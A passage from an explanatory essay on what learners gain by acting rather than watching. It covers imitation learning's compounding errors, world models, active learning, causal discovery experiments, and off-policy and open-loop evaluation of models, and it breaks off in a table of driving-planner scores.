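Recordings of a careful driver contain few examples of the car drifting towards the kerb. If a model trained to copy the driver drifts, it enters a situation that its training data barely cover, so its next action is likely to be worse. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls such mistakes compounding errors and notes that some robots carry out several movements before looking again, partly to reduce the number of decisions that can go wrong.

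In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step costs 1, and the clone has a chance ε of departing from the expert's action at each step. If it gets back on course immediately after every slip, the expected cost is Tε. But if it never gets back, an early slip spoils every later step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their upper bound on the cost as roughly

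T²ε, or T if that is smaller.

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, Tε is 1 and T²ε is 100, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure. The typical loss is smaller. The chance of at least one slip by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, which adds up to about 37 spoiled steps over the 100. With an error rate of 0.1%, the clone would lose about 5 steps out of 100 but about 19 out of 200, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss.

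The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The clone performs the task, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the clone trains again with those answers added to the records. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that this can't improve on plain cloning in the worst case. For example, if a car's first mistake sends it over a cliff, the expert's advice about what to do next can't help it recover.

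Drivers can recover from most mistakes. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), if recovering from a mistake adds at most μ to the total loss, the bound for DAgger grows with μT instead of T². For 100 steps and a μ of 5, μT is 500, while T² is 10,000.

DAgger requires the learner to act. One alternative is to disturb the expert's controls at random during recording, so that the records show how the expert recovers. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) mentions this method and questions how much of DAgger's advantage comes from preventing compounding errors. DAgger has worked better than cloning in many experiments, but few of them tested whether the way error was measured during training explained the difference. The theory therefore shows that flawless performances are incomplete training data, but not that only the learner's own mistakes can complete them.

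### Mistaking an action for evidence

A clone can also go wrong when the expert knew something that the records leave out. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a stock trader with private information who buys only before a price rises and sells only before it falls. The records contain the trades and the profits but not the information. A model trained on these records correctly learns that a profit follows every purchase in them.

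Suppose rises and falls are equally likely. The model has no information about which is coming, so it imitates the trader by buying half the time and selling half the time. Once it has bought, it predicts a profit with certainty, because every purchase in the records came before a rise. But its own purchases are unrelated to what the price does next, so only half of them make a profit. In the notation used earlier, P(profit | buy) is 1 and P(profit | do(buy)) is 0.5.

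Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed this problem in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) and called it a delusion, in which an agent "mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task". Something similar can happen with language models. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, a model without enough information to identify a research paper's author produces the name "Maxwell" as a guess. The name is now part of the text the model is continuing, and stated names are usually right in ordinary text, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

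Ortega's remedy is to have the model treat each of its actions as an intervention and learn about the situation only from what happens afterwards. This requires a causal model, which the records may not supply. But *Shaking the foundations* says the delusion doesn't arise if nothing hidden influenced both the actions and the observations. For example, a model trained to imitate a trader who used only published prices would avoid the delusion if the records included those prices.

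Douglas and colleagues describe a different failure that can occur even when no information is hidden. In their card game, a player plays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, a hand that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other hand loses. Suppose the records come from people who play at random. They win with three diamonds in one game out of eight and with a hand that starts with a heart in two out of eight, so two-thirds of the winning hands start with a heart.

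A model that plays as the recorded winners did will therefore start with a heart two-thirds of the time, although starting with a diamond is better for anyone who will follow it with two more. The model wins two-thirds of its games instead of all of them. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because it already predicts them perfectly. But if it retrains on its own winning games, it starts with a diamond half the time. After two more rounds of retraining, it starts with a diamond four-fifths of the time and wins 90% of its games. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads towards the best possible play and also removes delusions like the trader's.

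This is an advantage of acting, but the card game did not require it. The random players' records show that three diamonds win every time. A model that used them to predict the result of each possible hand, and then chose the best one, would play perfectly from the start. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) makes the general distinction between copying recorded behaviour and using records to compare actions. A model that copies can at best match the recorded behaviour, even if it predicts the future as an intermediate step. One that compares the effects of different actions can do better than the people in the records, provided the records show those effects.

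The trader's records contain no purchase before a fall. Yu constructs a set of two-action problems in which no amount of observation can guarantee a good choice, but a single well-chosen trial can.

### World models that ignore the action

Comparing the effects of actions is the job of a world model. But a world model can learn to ignore the action if the people or programs in the records always did the same thing. Write s for the present state, s′ for the next one, a for the action and π(a | s) for the behaviour policy that chose the recorded actions. What followed each state in the records is then

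P(s′ | s) = Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s).

If π always chose the same action in state s, the sum has only one nonzero term, and P(s′ | s) equals P(s′ | s, a) for that action. A model that ignores the action will predict these records as well as one that has learned what the action does.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests current world models for this problem. In one of its simulated tasks, Push-T, an agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The expert in the recordings always heads for the block when far from it. The researchers tested models trained on these recordings on Avoid-T, where the agent has to steer around the block. Every position and movement in Avoid-T also appeared in the Push-T recordings, but many combinations of the two were rare or missing.

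Nam and colleagues measured how sensitive the models were to the action by keeping the state the same, replacing the recorded action with others and checking how much the prediction changed. In all four of their original tasks, the models were less sensitive to the action where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. They still had the action as an input, however, and low sensitivity doesn't always mean a wrong prediction.

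Models that worked from images often planned badly on the new tasks, partly because they had trouble interpreting unfamiliar scenes. When the researchers supplied the exact positions of the objects instead, the models planned at least as well as before on tasks that involved no contact, such as Avoid-T. They still did worse on new tasks that required handling an object, and their prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times larger than on the original task.

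The difference between these two kinds of task suggests how far a model can generalize from records. If an agent's movement in open space depends only on its position and the command, a model can learn it from any recording of the agent moving there, wherever the block is. When the agent pushes the block, the result also depends on where and how the two touch, which recordings of other pushes may not cover. Nam and colleagues conclude that records must include the combinations of state and action that jointly determine each effect, but not every possible combination.

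### Taxi routes and detours

A model can also predict the next recorded action almost perfectly and still be fragile in use. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between points where real taxi rides in Manhattan had started or ended. They trained networks to predict each next turn without giving them a map. One network trained on the shortest routes, and another on random walks through the streets.

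Both networks almost always predicted a turn that the streets allowed. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of points. The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, provided the destination could still be reached. The table shows how often the whole route was still valid.

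| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 51% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips that long would include at least one. That is close to the share of trips that failed, so almost any detour seems to have been enough to make the network fail.

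The random walks were terrible examples of how to drive, but they were much better data about the streets because they included turns no sensible driver would make. The network trained on them was also larger and had far more data, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But an equally large network trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes did slightly worse than the one trained on exact shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly.

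They also tried to draw a map from the routes that the random-walk network generated. The map contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the network was far from recovering the real one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same network's internal activity and disagree. From that activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to move the taxi to another intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new location.

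According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. This happens mostly late in long trips when the destination is still far away, a situation that made up only 0.1% of its training data. When they strengthened the internal signal for the correct position, the network's success rate on detours rose from 63% to 72%. The network trained on shortest routes had a much poorer map, with only 13% of intersections passing the same accuracy test.

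Vafa and colleagues were right that a network can predict the next turn accurately and still have a bad map, but a bad route doesn't prove that the map is bad. In both studies, the choice of records mattered a great deal. One of the two networks handled detours well, although neither had ever driven a taxi.

### Minecraft and robot arms

In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Dreamer 4, the first system to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. From about 2,500 hours of recordings of human players, it learned a world model that predicts the results of actions. It then practised by reinforcement learning inside that model instead of in the game.

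Getting a diamond in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 got one in fewer than 1% of its attempts. Even a rare success is impressive for a task this long. Minecraft suits this method because players can recover from most mistakes and the recordings include most of what the players could see. The model therefore had most of the information behind their choices, unlike a model of the trader with private information.

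Robots have fewer recordings of this kind. Ordinary video is plentiful, but it often doesn't record the actions or physical conditions behind what it shows, as Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. For example, a film of a hand lifting a cup doesn't show how hard the fingers pressed.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, combined the two kinds of data. It first trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting missing parts of each scene in a compressed form. It then trained on fewer than 62 hours of robot arm video, paired with a record of the arm's movements. To plan, it predicted the results of many possible movements and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. In two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, it picked up objects and put them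 in the right place in about 65 to 80% of attempts.

This is good evidence that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching, and can link that knowledge to actions using a small number of recorded movements. Those movements were still interventions, even though the robot that made them wasn't the one tested.

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) groups two newer systems, V-JEPA 2.1 and LeWorldModel, with V-JEPA 2. Kim warns that a compressed description of a scene can be good enough for prediction and still leave out distinctions that matter for choosing an action. For example, in the AnyGoal tests, which included LeWorldModel, changing the goal in a two-room navigation task made the models' predictions more accurate, but the models that worked from images planned worse.

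### Whether a capable agent must contain a model

Some recent theorems bear on whether a model has to act, though they may not settle it. In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps choosing well under a wide range of changes to that environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens and colleagues, proves a related result for agents that can achieve many different goals in a single environment. Someone who knew only how such an agent behaves could reconstruct an approximate model of its environment.

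The proof does this by giving the agent choices between bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The agent can bet that ten presses will open the door at most k times, or that they will open it more often than that. A good agent takes the second bet when k is 2, because it wins 62% of the time, and switches to the first when k is 3, because that bet then wins 65% of the time. The switch at 3 out of 10 shows that the agent's behaviour reflects a chance of about 30%, and longer series of presses would give a more precise figure. An observer can recover the whole model by repeating this for every action and result.

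The original proof assumed that the agent never chooses at random and can see the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions and shows that somewhat less capable agents must contain a model too.

These theorems concern what a capable agent contains, regardless of how it learned. They would apply to an agent that learned from other people's experiments, and to an exact copy of a trained robot even if the copy had never moved. They don't apply to an agent that is good at only a narrow range of tasks. The taxi network trained on shortest routes, for example, did its usual job almost perfectly with a poor internal map, but failed when detours made the job more varied.

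The theorem about causal models supports, in one respect, the view that a model must be tested by acting. Observations alone can't settle the effects of every action, so an agent that adapts to almost any change must have got some of its causal knowledge from assumptions or interventions. But someone else could have made those interventions.

### How language models learn now

Language models once seemed the clearest example of learning to act by reading. Their training text includes instructions, experiments, arguments and repair manuals, along with what happened when people followed them. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that predicting such text can teach a network both what people do and what tends to happen as a result.

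Zhu describes the training of today's leading models as next-token prediction followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a person or an automatic test rewards the model by scoring its attempts at tasks such as writing a program. Sutton's objection that a language model never learns from the results of its own words therefore applies to next-token prediction but not to reinforcement learning.

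Reinforcement learning also trains a model in the situations that its own output creates. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this is one reason it helps, since training a model on its own actions corrects both the trader's delusion and the mistake in the card game. Lampinen and colleagues expect models with such training to be better at experimenting than models trained only on text.

The success of a current model at running experiments or using software therefore can't establish whether reading was enough or whether trial and reward were necessary. To find out, researchers would have to test the same network before and after it began to learn from its own attempts. Chinchilla had no such training when it solved the puzzle about colour, shape and texture, so its success is better evidence of what a network can learn from text alone, even though it was a much weaker model than those of 2026.

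## What a learner gains by choosing its own observations

A learner that only watches may eventually find the right answer but take far too long to be useful. Choosing what to observe can reduce the number of observations it needs from a thousand to ten, or save very little, depending on what it is trying to learn.

### Finding a cut-off

Suppose a type of fuse blows whenever the current exceeds a fixed cut-off between 0 and 1 amp, and an engineer wants to find the cut-off to within 0.001 amps. If she watches fuses in ordinary use, with currents that vary evenly over that range, she learns from each fuse only whether the cut-off is above or below its current. After n fuses, the nearest readings on either side of the cut-off are about 2/n amps apart on average. With a thousand fuses, this gap averages about 0.002 amps, and its midpoint is within 0.001 amps of the cut-off about 86% of the time.

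If she can set the current herself, she starts at 0.5. If the fuse blows, she tries 0.25, and if it doesn't, she tries 0.75. Each test halves the gap, so after ten tests the gap is 1/2¹⁰, which is less than 0.001. To get within a millionth she would need 20 tests, compared with about a million observations if she couldn't choose the current.

Learning by watching is slow because most observations add nothing. Once she knows that the cut-off is between 0.40 and 0.42, she can already predict what will happen to the 98% of fuses that carry a current outside that range. Thinking harder about those fuses won't help her narrow the range.

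She can get much of this benefit from passive observation, without setting any currents. Suppose a warehouse holds a thousand used fuses, each labelled with the highest current it carried, and it takes an hour to open one and see whether it blew. If she starts with the fuse nearest 0.5 and keeps halving the gap, she will finish in about ten hours.

Li, Wang and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World*, trained a model to answer questions about a room by moving a virtual camera, which also leaves the room unchanged. Compared with the starting model, it gained 0.6% on questions answerable from the first view and 16.3% on those that needed a lot of exploration. It used 50 to 70% fewer images than other open-source systems. The extra training may explain some of the gain, but the larger gain on questions that needed exploration suggests that choosing the view helped.

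Choosing helps much less when the engineer is looking for something rare. Suppose the fuse fails only in a band 0.001 amp wide, which could be any of 1,000 such bands. A test that finds nothing rules out just one band, so trying them in order takes about 500 tests on average. Waiting for the current to fall in the right band by chance takes about 1,000 observations.

### Questioning a hidden machine

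In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that choosing can help with a much more complicated problem, learning how a finite automaton works. This is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, in which each input moves it from one state to another. An observer can't see the state, only a yes-or-no output. For example, a door might be open whenever the number of presses on a button is a multiple of three. Angluin's algorithm tries some sequences of presses, then adds further presses to tell the states apart:

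| Presses so far | Door now | Door after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open | Closed |
| 1 | Closed | Closed |
| 2 | Closed | Open |
| 3 | Open | Closed |

The door is closed after one press and after two, but pressing again gives a different result in each case, so these must be different states. Three presses give the same results as none, so the algorithm treats them as one state and proposes a machine with three states. A teacher then either confirms the proposal or gives a sequence on which it fails, which reveals a missing state. The algorithm never needs more proposals than the real machine has states, and the total number of questions grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

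Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that learning from random examples can be far harder. An efficient method that could learn every such machine from examples someone else supplied, even if it predicted only slightly better than a coin toss, could also break well-known codes, including the RSA code that protects much internet traffic. So if those codes are secure, no such method exists.

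The examples contain enough information. There are about 10⁴³⁰ possible machines with 100 states and two buttons, but 10,000 random examples would very probably rule out every one that is wrong more than 10% of the time. A learner with unlimited computing power could search for a machine that fits the examples and rely on it, but that search is difficult for any real learner.

Both results depend on their assumptions. Angluin's learner can return the machine to its starting state before each test, and it has a teacher, though random checks can replace the teacher if a few errors are acceptable. Kearns and Valiant considered the hardest machines to learn. In 1993 Kearns, Yoav Freund and others showed that a learner can efficiently learn to predict typical machines by watching their responses to random inputs. "Typical" here means that the output for each state is random. Passive data may therefore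 be enough to learn many machines that were not designed to hide information.

### Counting experiments

With causal questions, watching for longer may never be enough, as with the log that could not show whether the weather moves the barometer. Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out in 2005 how many experiments are enough to find every causal link among N variables. If an experimenter can randomize any number of variables at once, the answer is at most

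⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is 7 for 100 variables. An experimenter who can randomize only one variable at a time may need N − 1 experiments, or 99.

Seven experiments can be enough if passive records already show which of the 100 variables are directly linked, but not which way each link runs. The learner numbers the variables from 1 to 100 in binary, using seven digits. In the first experiment it randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomizes one of them and leaves the other alone. The link runs towards the variable left alone if that variable responds, and the other way if it doesn't.

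These counts assume that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, that no two influences exactly cancel out, and that each experiment is large enough to measure every association accurately. In practice, an experimenter may not be able to randomize 50 variables at once.

They are also worst cases. Suppose rain and a sprinkler each wet a lawn, and the sprinkler runs on a timer, regardless of the weather. In a log, wet grass will be related to both rain and the sprinkler, but rain and the sprinkler will be unrelated to each other. Under the same assumptions, this pattern is possible only if the wet grass is the effect, so an observer can find the direction of both links without an experiment.

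### The curse of passive data

Even a learner that acts may learn very slowly if it can't use its results to decide what to do next. Xiao, Lee and colleagues studied learners that must fix their rule for choosing actions before they collect any data, in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A hospital might require this so it can approve the rule in advance. The paper calls the resulting data passive, even though the learner intervenes to collect them.

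Suppose there are A possible actions and S states, and each episode lasts H steps. Xiao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, even the best fixed rule needs on the order of

A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

episodes to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the highest possible. With 4 actions, 11 states and 10 steps, this is 4¹⁰/ε², or about a million divided by ε². For an ε of 0.1 it is about 100 million episodes, give or take a constant factor.

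A row of ten doors shows where the exponent comes from. Each door has four buttons, one of which opens it, and pressing any other ends the attempt. Someone who presses buttons at random gets through all ten doors about once in a million attempts. A learner who remembers which button opened each door can go straight to the next one. The learner fails at most three times at each door, so needs at most 31 attempts. Someone could learn the first button just as quickly from the random presser's records, but couldn't use it to reach the later doors more often, because the presses would still be random.

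Learning from passive data takes only a little more data when the number of steps is small. For a single choice among four drugs, the bound is 4/ε², and assigning the drugs at random works about as well as adjusting the choice along the way. For three steps, the bound is 64/ε². The amount of data needed also stops growing exponentially if the experimenter can start from any state. An experimenter who can start at any door has only 40 buttons to try.

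Records from an expert can help even more, since the learner could copy a single recording of someone walking through all ten doors. Xiao and colleagues point out that promising results in offline learning nearly always come from records of a near-optimal policy with some noise added. They consider such records unrealistic. They also prove that a learner starting with a near-optimal policy can still need exponentially many observations in the worst case, because the remaining improvement may be behind a long row of doors.

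### Three frames of a falling apple

Gwern counts the freedom to choose data as an advantage of agents, but a clever enough observer might need very little data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued this in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes pictures, one bit a second. Each picture contains about four million bits, and a new one arrives every ten years. Humans much cleverer than today's work out the physics of the senders' world from the first few pictures, long before anyone can reply.

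Yudkowsky concludes that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. The third frame matters because calculating an acceleration takes three positions, and two give only a speed. He accepts that one bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But twenty well-chosen bits could in principle single out one theory from a million, and a picture contains millions of bits.

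The pseudonymous blogger titotal replied in 2023 that three frames fit infinitely many possible laws. They don't show that gravity weakens with distance, for example, because a simulation with a constant downward pull would produce the same images. A calculation supports this objection. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about 1.1 cm further in the second interval than in the first. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for such a fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, a distance smaller than the width of an atom.

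Some readers answered that frames that fit both theories aren't evidence for Newton's either, and that Newton's theory may seem simpler only because people learn it first. titotal replied that relativity seems natural to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, neither of which the frames show. Another reader argued that the known laws of physics might fit in less than a kilobyte, while a few real images contain megabytes. But most of that data describes the scene rather than the laws. If the frames fix the apple's acceleration to within 1%, they supply about seven bits about it, however many pixels the camera has. The observer must also work out that there is a camera, a planet and an apple, and describing those may take more bits than describing the laws.

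An ideal reasoner lists every theory it can express, so Yudkowsky's claim is hard to refute if it means only that relativity would be on the list. That is a much weaker claim than saying the reasoner would have grounds to rely on relativity. His story better supports the idea that thinking can replace some data. It can for the machine with 100 states, because the examples contain the answer and the hard part is finding it. But even an ideal reasoner would need about a thousand random observations to locate the fuse's cut-off that precisely.

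### Rediscovering relativity from old texts

Researchers have proposed trying a version of this with language models. Antena 3's *Șeful Google DeepMind face o predicție terifiantă* (2026) reports a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to train an AI on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose testing whether AI can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

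An ordinary language model can't take this test fairly, because its training data contains the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of fast-moving bodies, and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right 87% of the time when the text named the ideas, but 48% of the time when the text disguised them, no better than guessing. Its score on relativity stayed at 100%, because the formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable even with its symbols renamed.

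Several groups have therefore trained models only on old texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models with cut-off dates from 1875 to 1930. One of them, TypewriterLM, has about 7 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. On average, it takes 30% more bits to encode text from after 1913 than text from before. We would expect this if no later knowledge had leaked into its training data, though changes in vocabulary would have a similar effect.

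*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, with extra training on physics. Its developer then used reinforcement learning to teach it to explain why nineteenth-century physics fails to account for certain results, such as radioactive decay. It scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better. But the questions include the puzzling results, whereas physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from thousands of others, most of which posed no threat to existing theories.

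Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, doubts that fitting old data could lead to relativity. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that bodies of different mass fall at the same rate, as Newton's theory requires, and the only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit. A model trained to reduce its errors would have gained little by replacing the theory, and might instead have accounted for the anomaly by adding a planet like Vulcan. Zahavy accepts that a current model could plausibly derive relativity from the assumptions Einstein had by 1915, but he thinks finding those assumptions requires a system that can simulate physical experience, as Einstein did in his thought experiments.

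This is a good argument against relying on prediction errors alone, but it doesn't show that a learner must experiment. Einstein did no experiments on gravity. After explaining Mercury's orbit, his theory had its next success with a well-chosen observation. It predicted that the Sun would bend starlight grazing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds, about 1/2,000 of a degree and twice the Newtonian figure. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found a shift close to his prediction. With the instruments of the time, no number of ordinary photographs of the night sky could have shown which figure was right.

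### Kittens on a carousel

A learner might also benefit from acting even if it gets no extra information. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested this with pairs of kittens that they kept in the dark for all but three hours a day. During those hours, one kitten walked around inside a striped cylinder, wearing a harness. A bar connected the harness to a basket that carried the other kitten through the same movements, so both saw much the same things.

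Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws as they approached a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The carried kittens did not, though they soon caught up once they could move freely in the light. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to see the results of its own movements to learn to guide them by sight.

The walking kittens may also have paid more attention. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues found that kittens could learn to avoid the drop without walking around if they had something interesting to watch, such as toy cars racing round a track. This weakens the argument that kittens must move to learn about depth. It weakens the claim about paws less, because a kitten needs to know how its own leg moves to place a paw.

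### People who test and people who watch

The psychologists David Lagnado and Steven Sloman found in 2004 that people learned causal structure better by intervening than by watching, largely because an intervention shows which event came first. Someone who only watched could have used the same clue if they had seen the events in the order they happened.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked 306 adults to work out which of four objects turned on a machine. For some participants, any one of the right objects turned it on, while for others all of them had to be used at once. A third of the participants chose their own tests. Each person in another third watched the tests and results of one person from the first group. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's tests.

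When the machine needed all the right objects, 69% of the testers identified them exactly, compared with 45% of the watchers and 12% of the proposers. Random guessing would have succeeded about 6% of the time. The testers and watchers had the same evidence, so a perfect reasoner would have done equally well in either group. The testers may have done better because they chose tests to answer their own questions. The proposers also had questions in mind but got answers to other people's questions, which may have confused them.

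Five ideal tests might have been enough to identify the right one of 32 possible explanations, because each on-or-off result can at best halve the number remaining. The testers used more, averaging 9.6 tests when the machine needed every right object and 6.4 when any one of them was enough.

Choosing tests well is itself a skill. A learner that seeks out whatever it can't predict may get stuck watching television static, which never becomes predictable. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that children may avoid this by seeking "empowerment", which is high when varied actions have varied but predictable results. A learner seeking empowerment would have no reason to watch static, because nothing it does changes the pattern.

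Samiei and colleagues also gave their task to six language models from 2025, all of which chose their own tests. The table shows how often each model identified both the objects and the rule.

| | Machine needs all the right objects | Any right object is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who tested | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
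| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules, and newer models may do better still. Most of the other models tested had much more trouble when the machine needed all the right objects. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes the same weakness in earlier tests of language models and notes that adults share it.

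Samiei and colleagues conclude that language models do not consistently gain from choosing their own tests. Their results can't show this, because they had the adults watch someone else's tests but never had a model do the same.

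## Testing a model before it is put to use

A hospital that has fitted a dosing rule to past patient records still has to decide whether doctors should follow it. A trial would help, but trials are slow and can hurt people. Model builders have therefore developed faster, safer tests that can provide some of the same evidence.

### Reweighting old records

Suppose a clinic reminds patients of their appointments with message A or message B. For each of 100 patients, a computer picked the message at random, with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B. It sent A to 80 patients, of whom 40 came, and B to 20, of whom 14 came. The clinic wants to know how many would come if it always sent B.

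It can estimate this without sending another message. Write x for what the clinic knew about a patient, a for the message it sent, and r for the result (1 if the patient came and 0 if not). If μ is the behaviour policy that chose the recorded messages and π is the new policy, the estimated value of the new policy over n patients is

V = (1/n) Σ [π(a|x)/μ(a|x)] r.

The ratio in brackets is a weight. For "always B", each patient who got A has a weight of 0 and each who got B a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so V = (5 × 14)/100 = 0.70. For "always A", each patient who got A has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so V = (1.25 × 40)/100 = 0.50. The method works because an action appears in the records at rate μ, and multiplying by π/μ makes it count as often as the new policy would choose it.

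With complete counts, reweighting gives the same answer as the adjustment formula. In the hospital where a helpful drug looked harmful, doctors treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Reweighting the deaths among treated patients gives (120/0.8 + 5/0.2)/1,000 = 17.5%, the death rate already found for treating everyone. Like the formula, reweighting goes wrong if doctors had reasons for treating that weren't recorded, because their probabilities of treating each patient, unlike a computer's, aren't on file and have to be estimated from the recorded facts.

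The estimates can also be very noisy. The figure of 0.70 depends on 20 patients who each count five times, and its standard error is about 0.17, so B's lead could be due to chance. Statisticians often reduce the noise by starting from a model's prediction and reweighting only its errors. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of patients will come after message B, or 12 of the 20. Because 14 came, two more than predicted, the estimate is 0.60 + (5 × 2)/100, which is again 0.70, but with a standard error of about 0.10.

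Noise is a much bigger problem when a policy makes many decisions in a row, because the weights multiply. If a treatment involves 20 decisions, and the doctors had an even chance of agreeing with the new policy on each, only about one patient in a million would have received the whole course that the policy recommends. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes a test of four reweighting methods on hospital records of sepsis treatment, and concludes that all four are unreliable for evaluating policies from those records.

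If the clinic had never sent message B, its records would lack coverage and could not support a valid estimate for "always B". The formula would still give a value of 0 because untried actions add nothing to the sum, as Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito show in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026). A careless analyst would conclude that the message never works. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that programs that learn from such records can fail catastrophically, and suggests restricting them to actions that the old policy sometimes took. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito instead borrow records from similar places, such as another hospital that did try the treatment.

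Reweighting therefore saves the clinic a new trial only because someone has already acted. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) points out that an organization can guarantee the coverage later estimates need by giving every action a small chance of being chosen whenever a policy is in use. Yahoo had records of news articles shown at random on its front page. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, ran new algorithms on these records, counting only the visits on which an algorithm chose the article the visitor had actually seen. The results agreed well with tests on live visitors.

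### Driving along a recording

A self-driving car makes far more than 20 decisions on a journey, so its makers can't rely on reweighting. Many use an open-loop test, which compares a model's outputs with a recording that the outputs cannot affect. The model receives a recording of what a human driver saw, and testers score how closely its steering outputs match what the driver did. In a closed-loop test, the model's outputs control the car, in a simulator or on a road, and testers judge what happens.

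Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer in a simulated town, then measured their steering error on recorded driving and the share of journeys they completed when they drove. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between the two measures had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Two models had similar steering errors, but one completed most of its journeys and the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A turn lasts a few seconds, so one bad turn hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

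The direction of small errors matters too. A car that points 1° to the left and then 1° to the right stays in its lane. At 10 metres a second, a car that always points 1° to the left drifts 1.7 metres in ten seconds, even though its errors are no larger.

When Codevilla and colleagues added side cameras and random disturbances to the test recordings, so that the models also had to steer from positions a good driver avoids, the correlation rose to 0.77. So a good part of the failure came from poorly chosen recordings rather than from the lack of action.

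*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports a negative correlation between planners' open-loop and closed-loop scores. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and come from nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. In the closed-loop test shown here, other cars react to the planner.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
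|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
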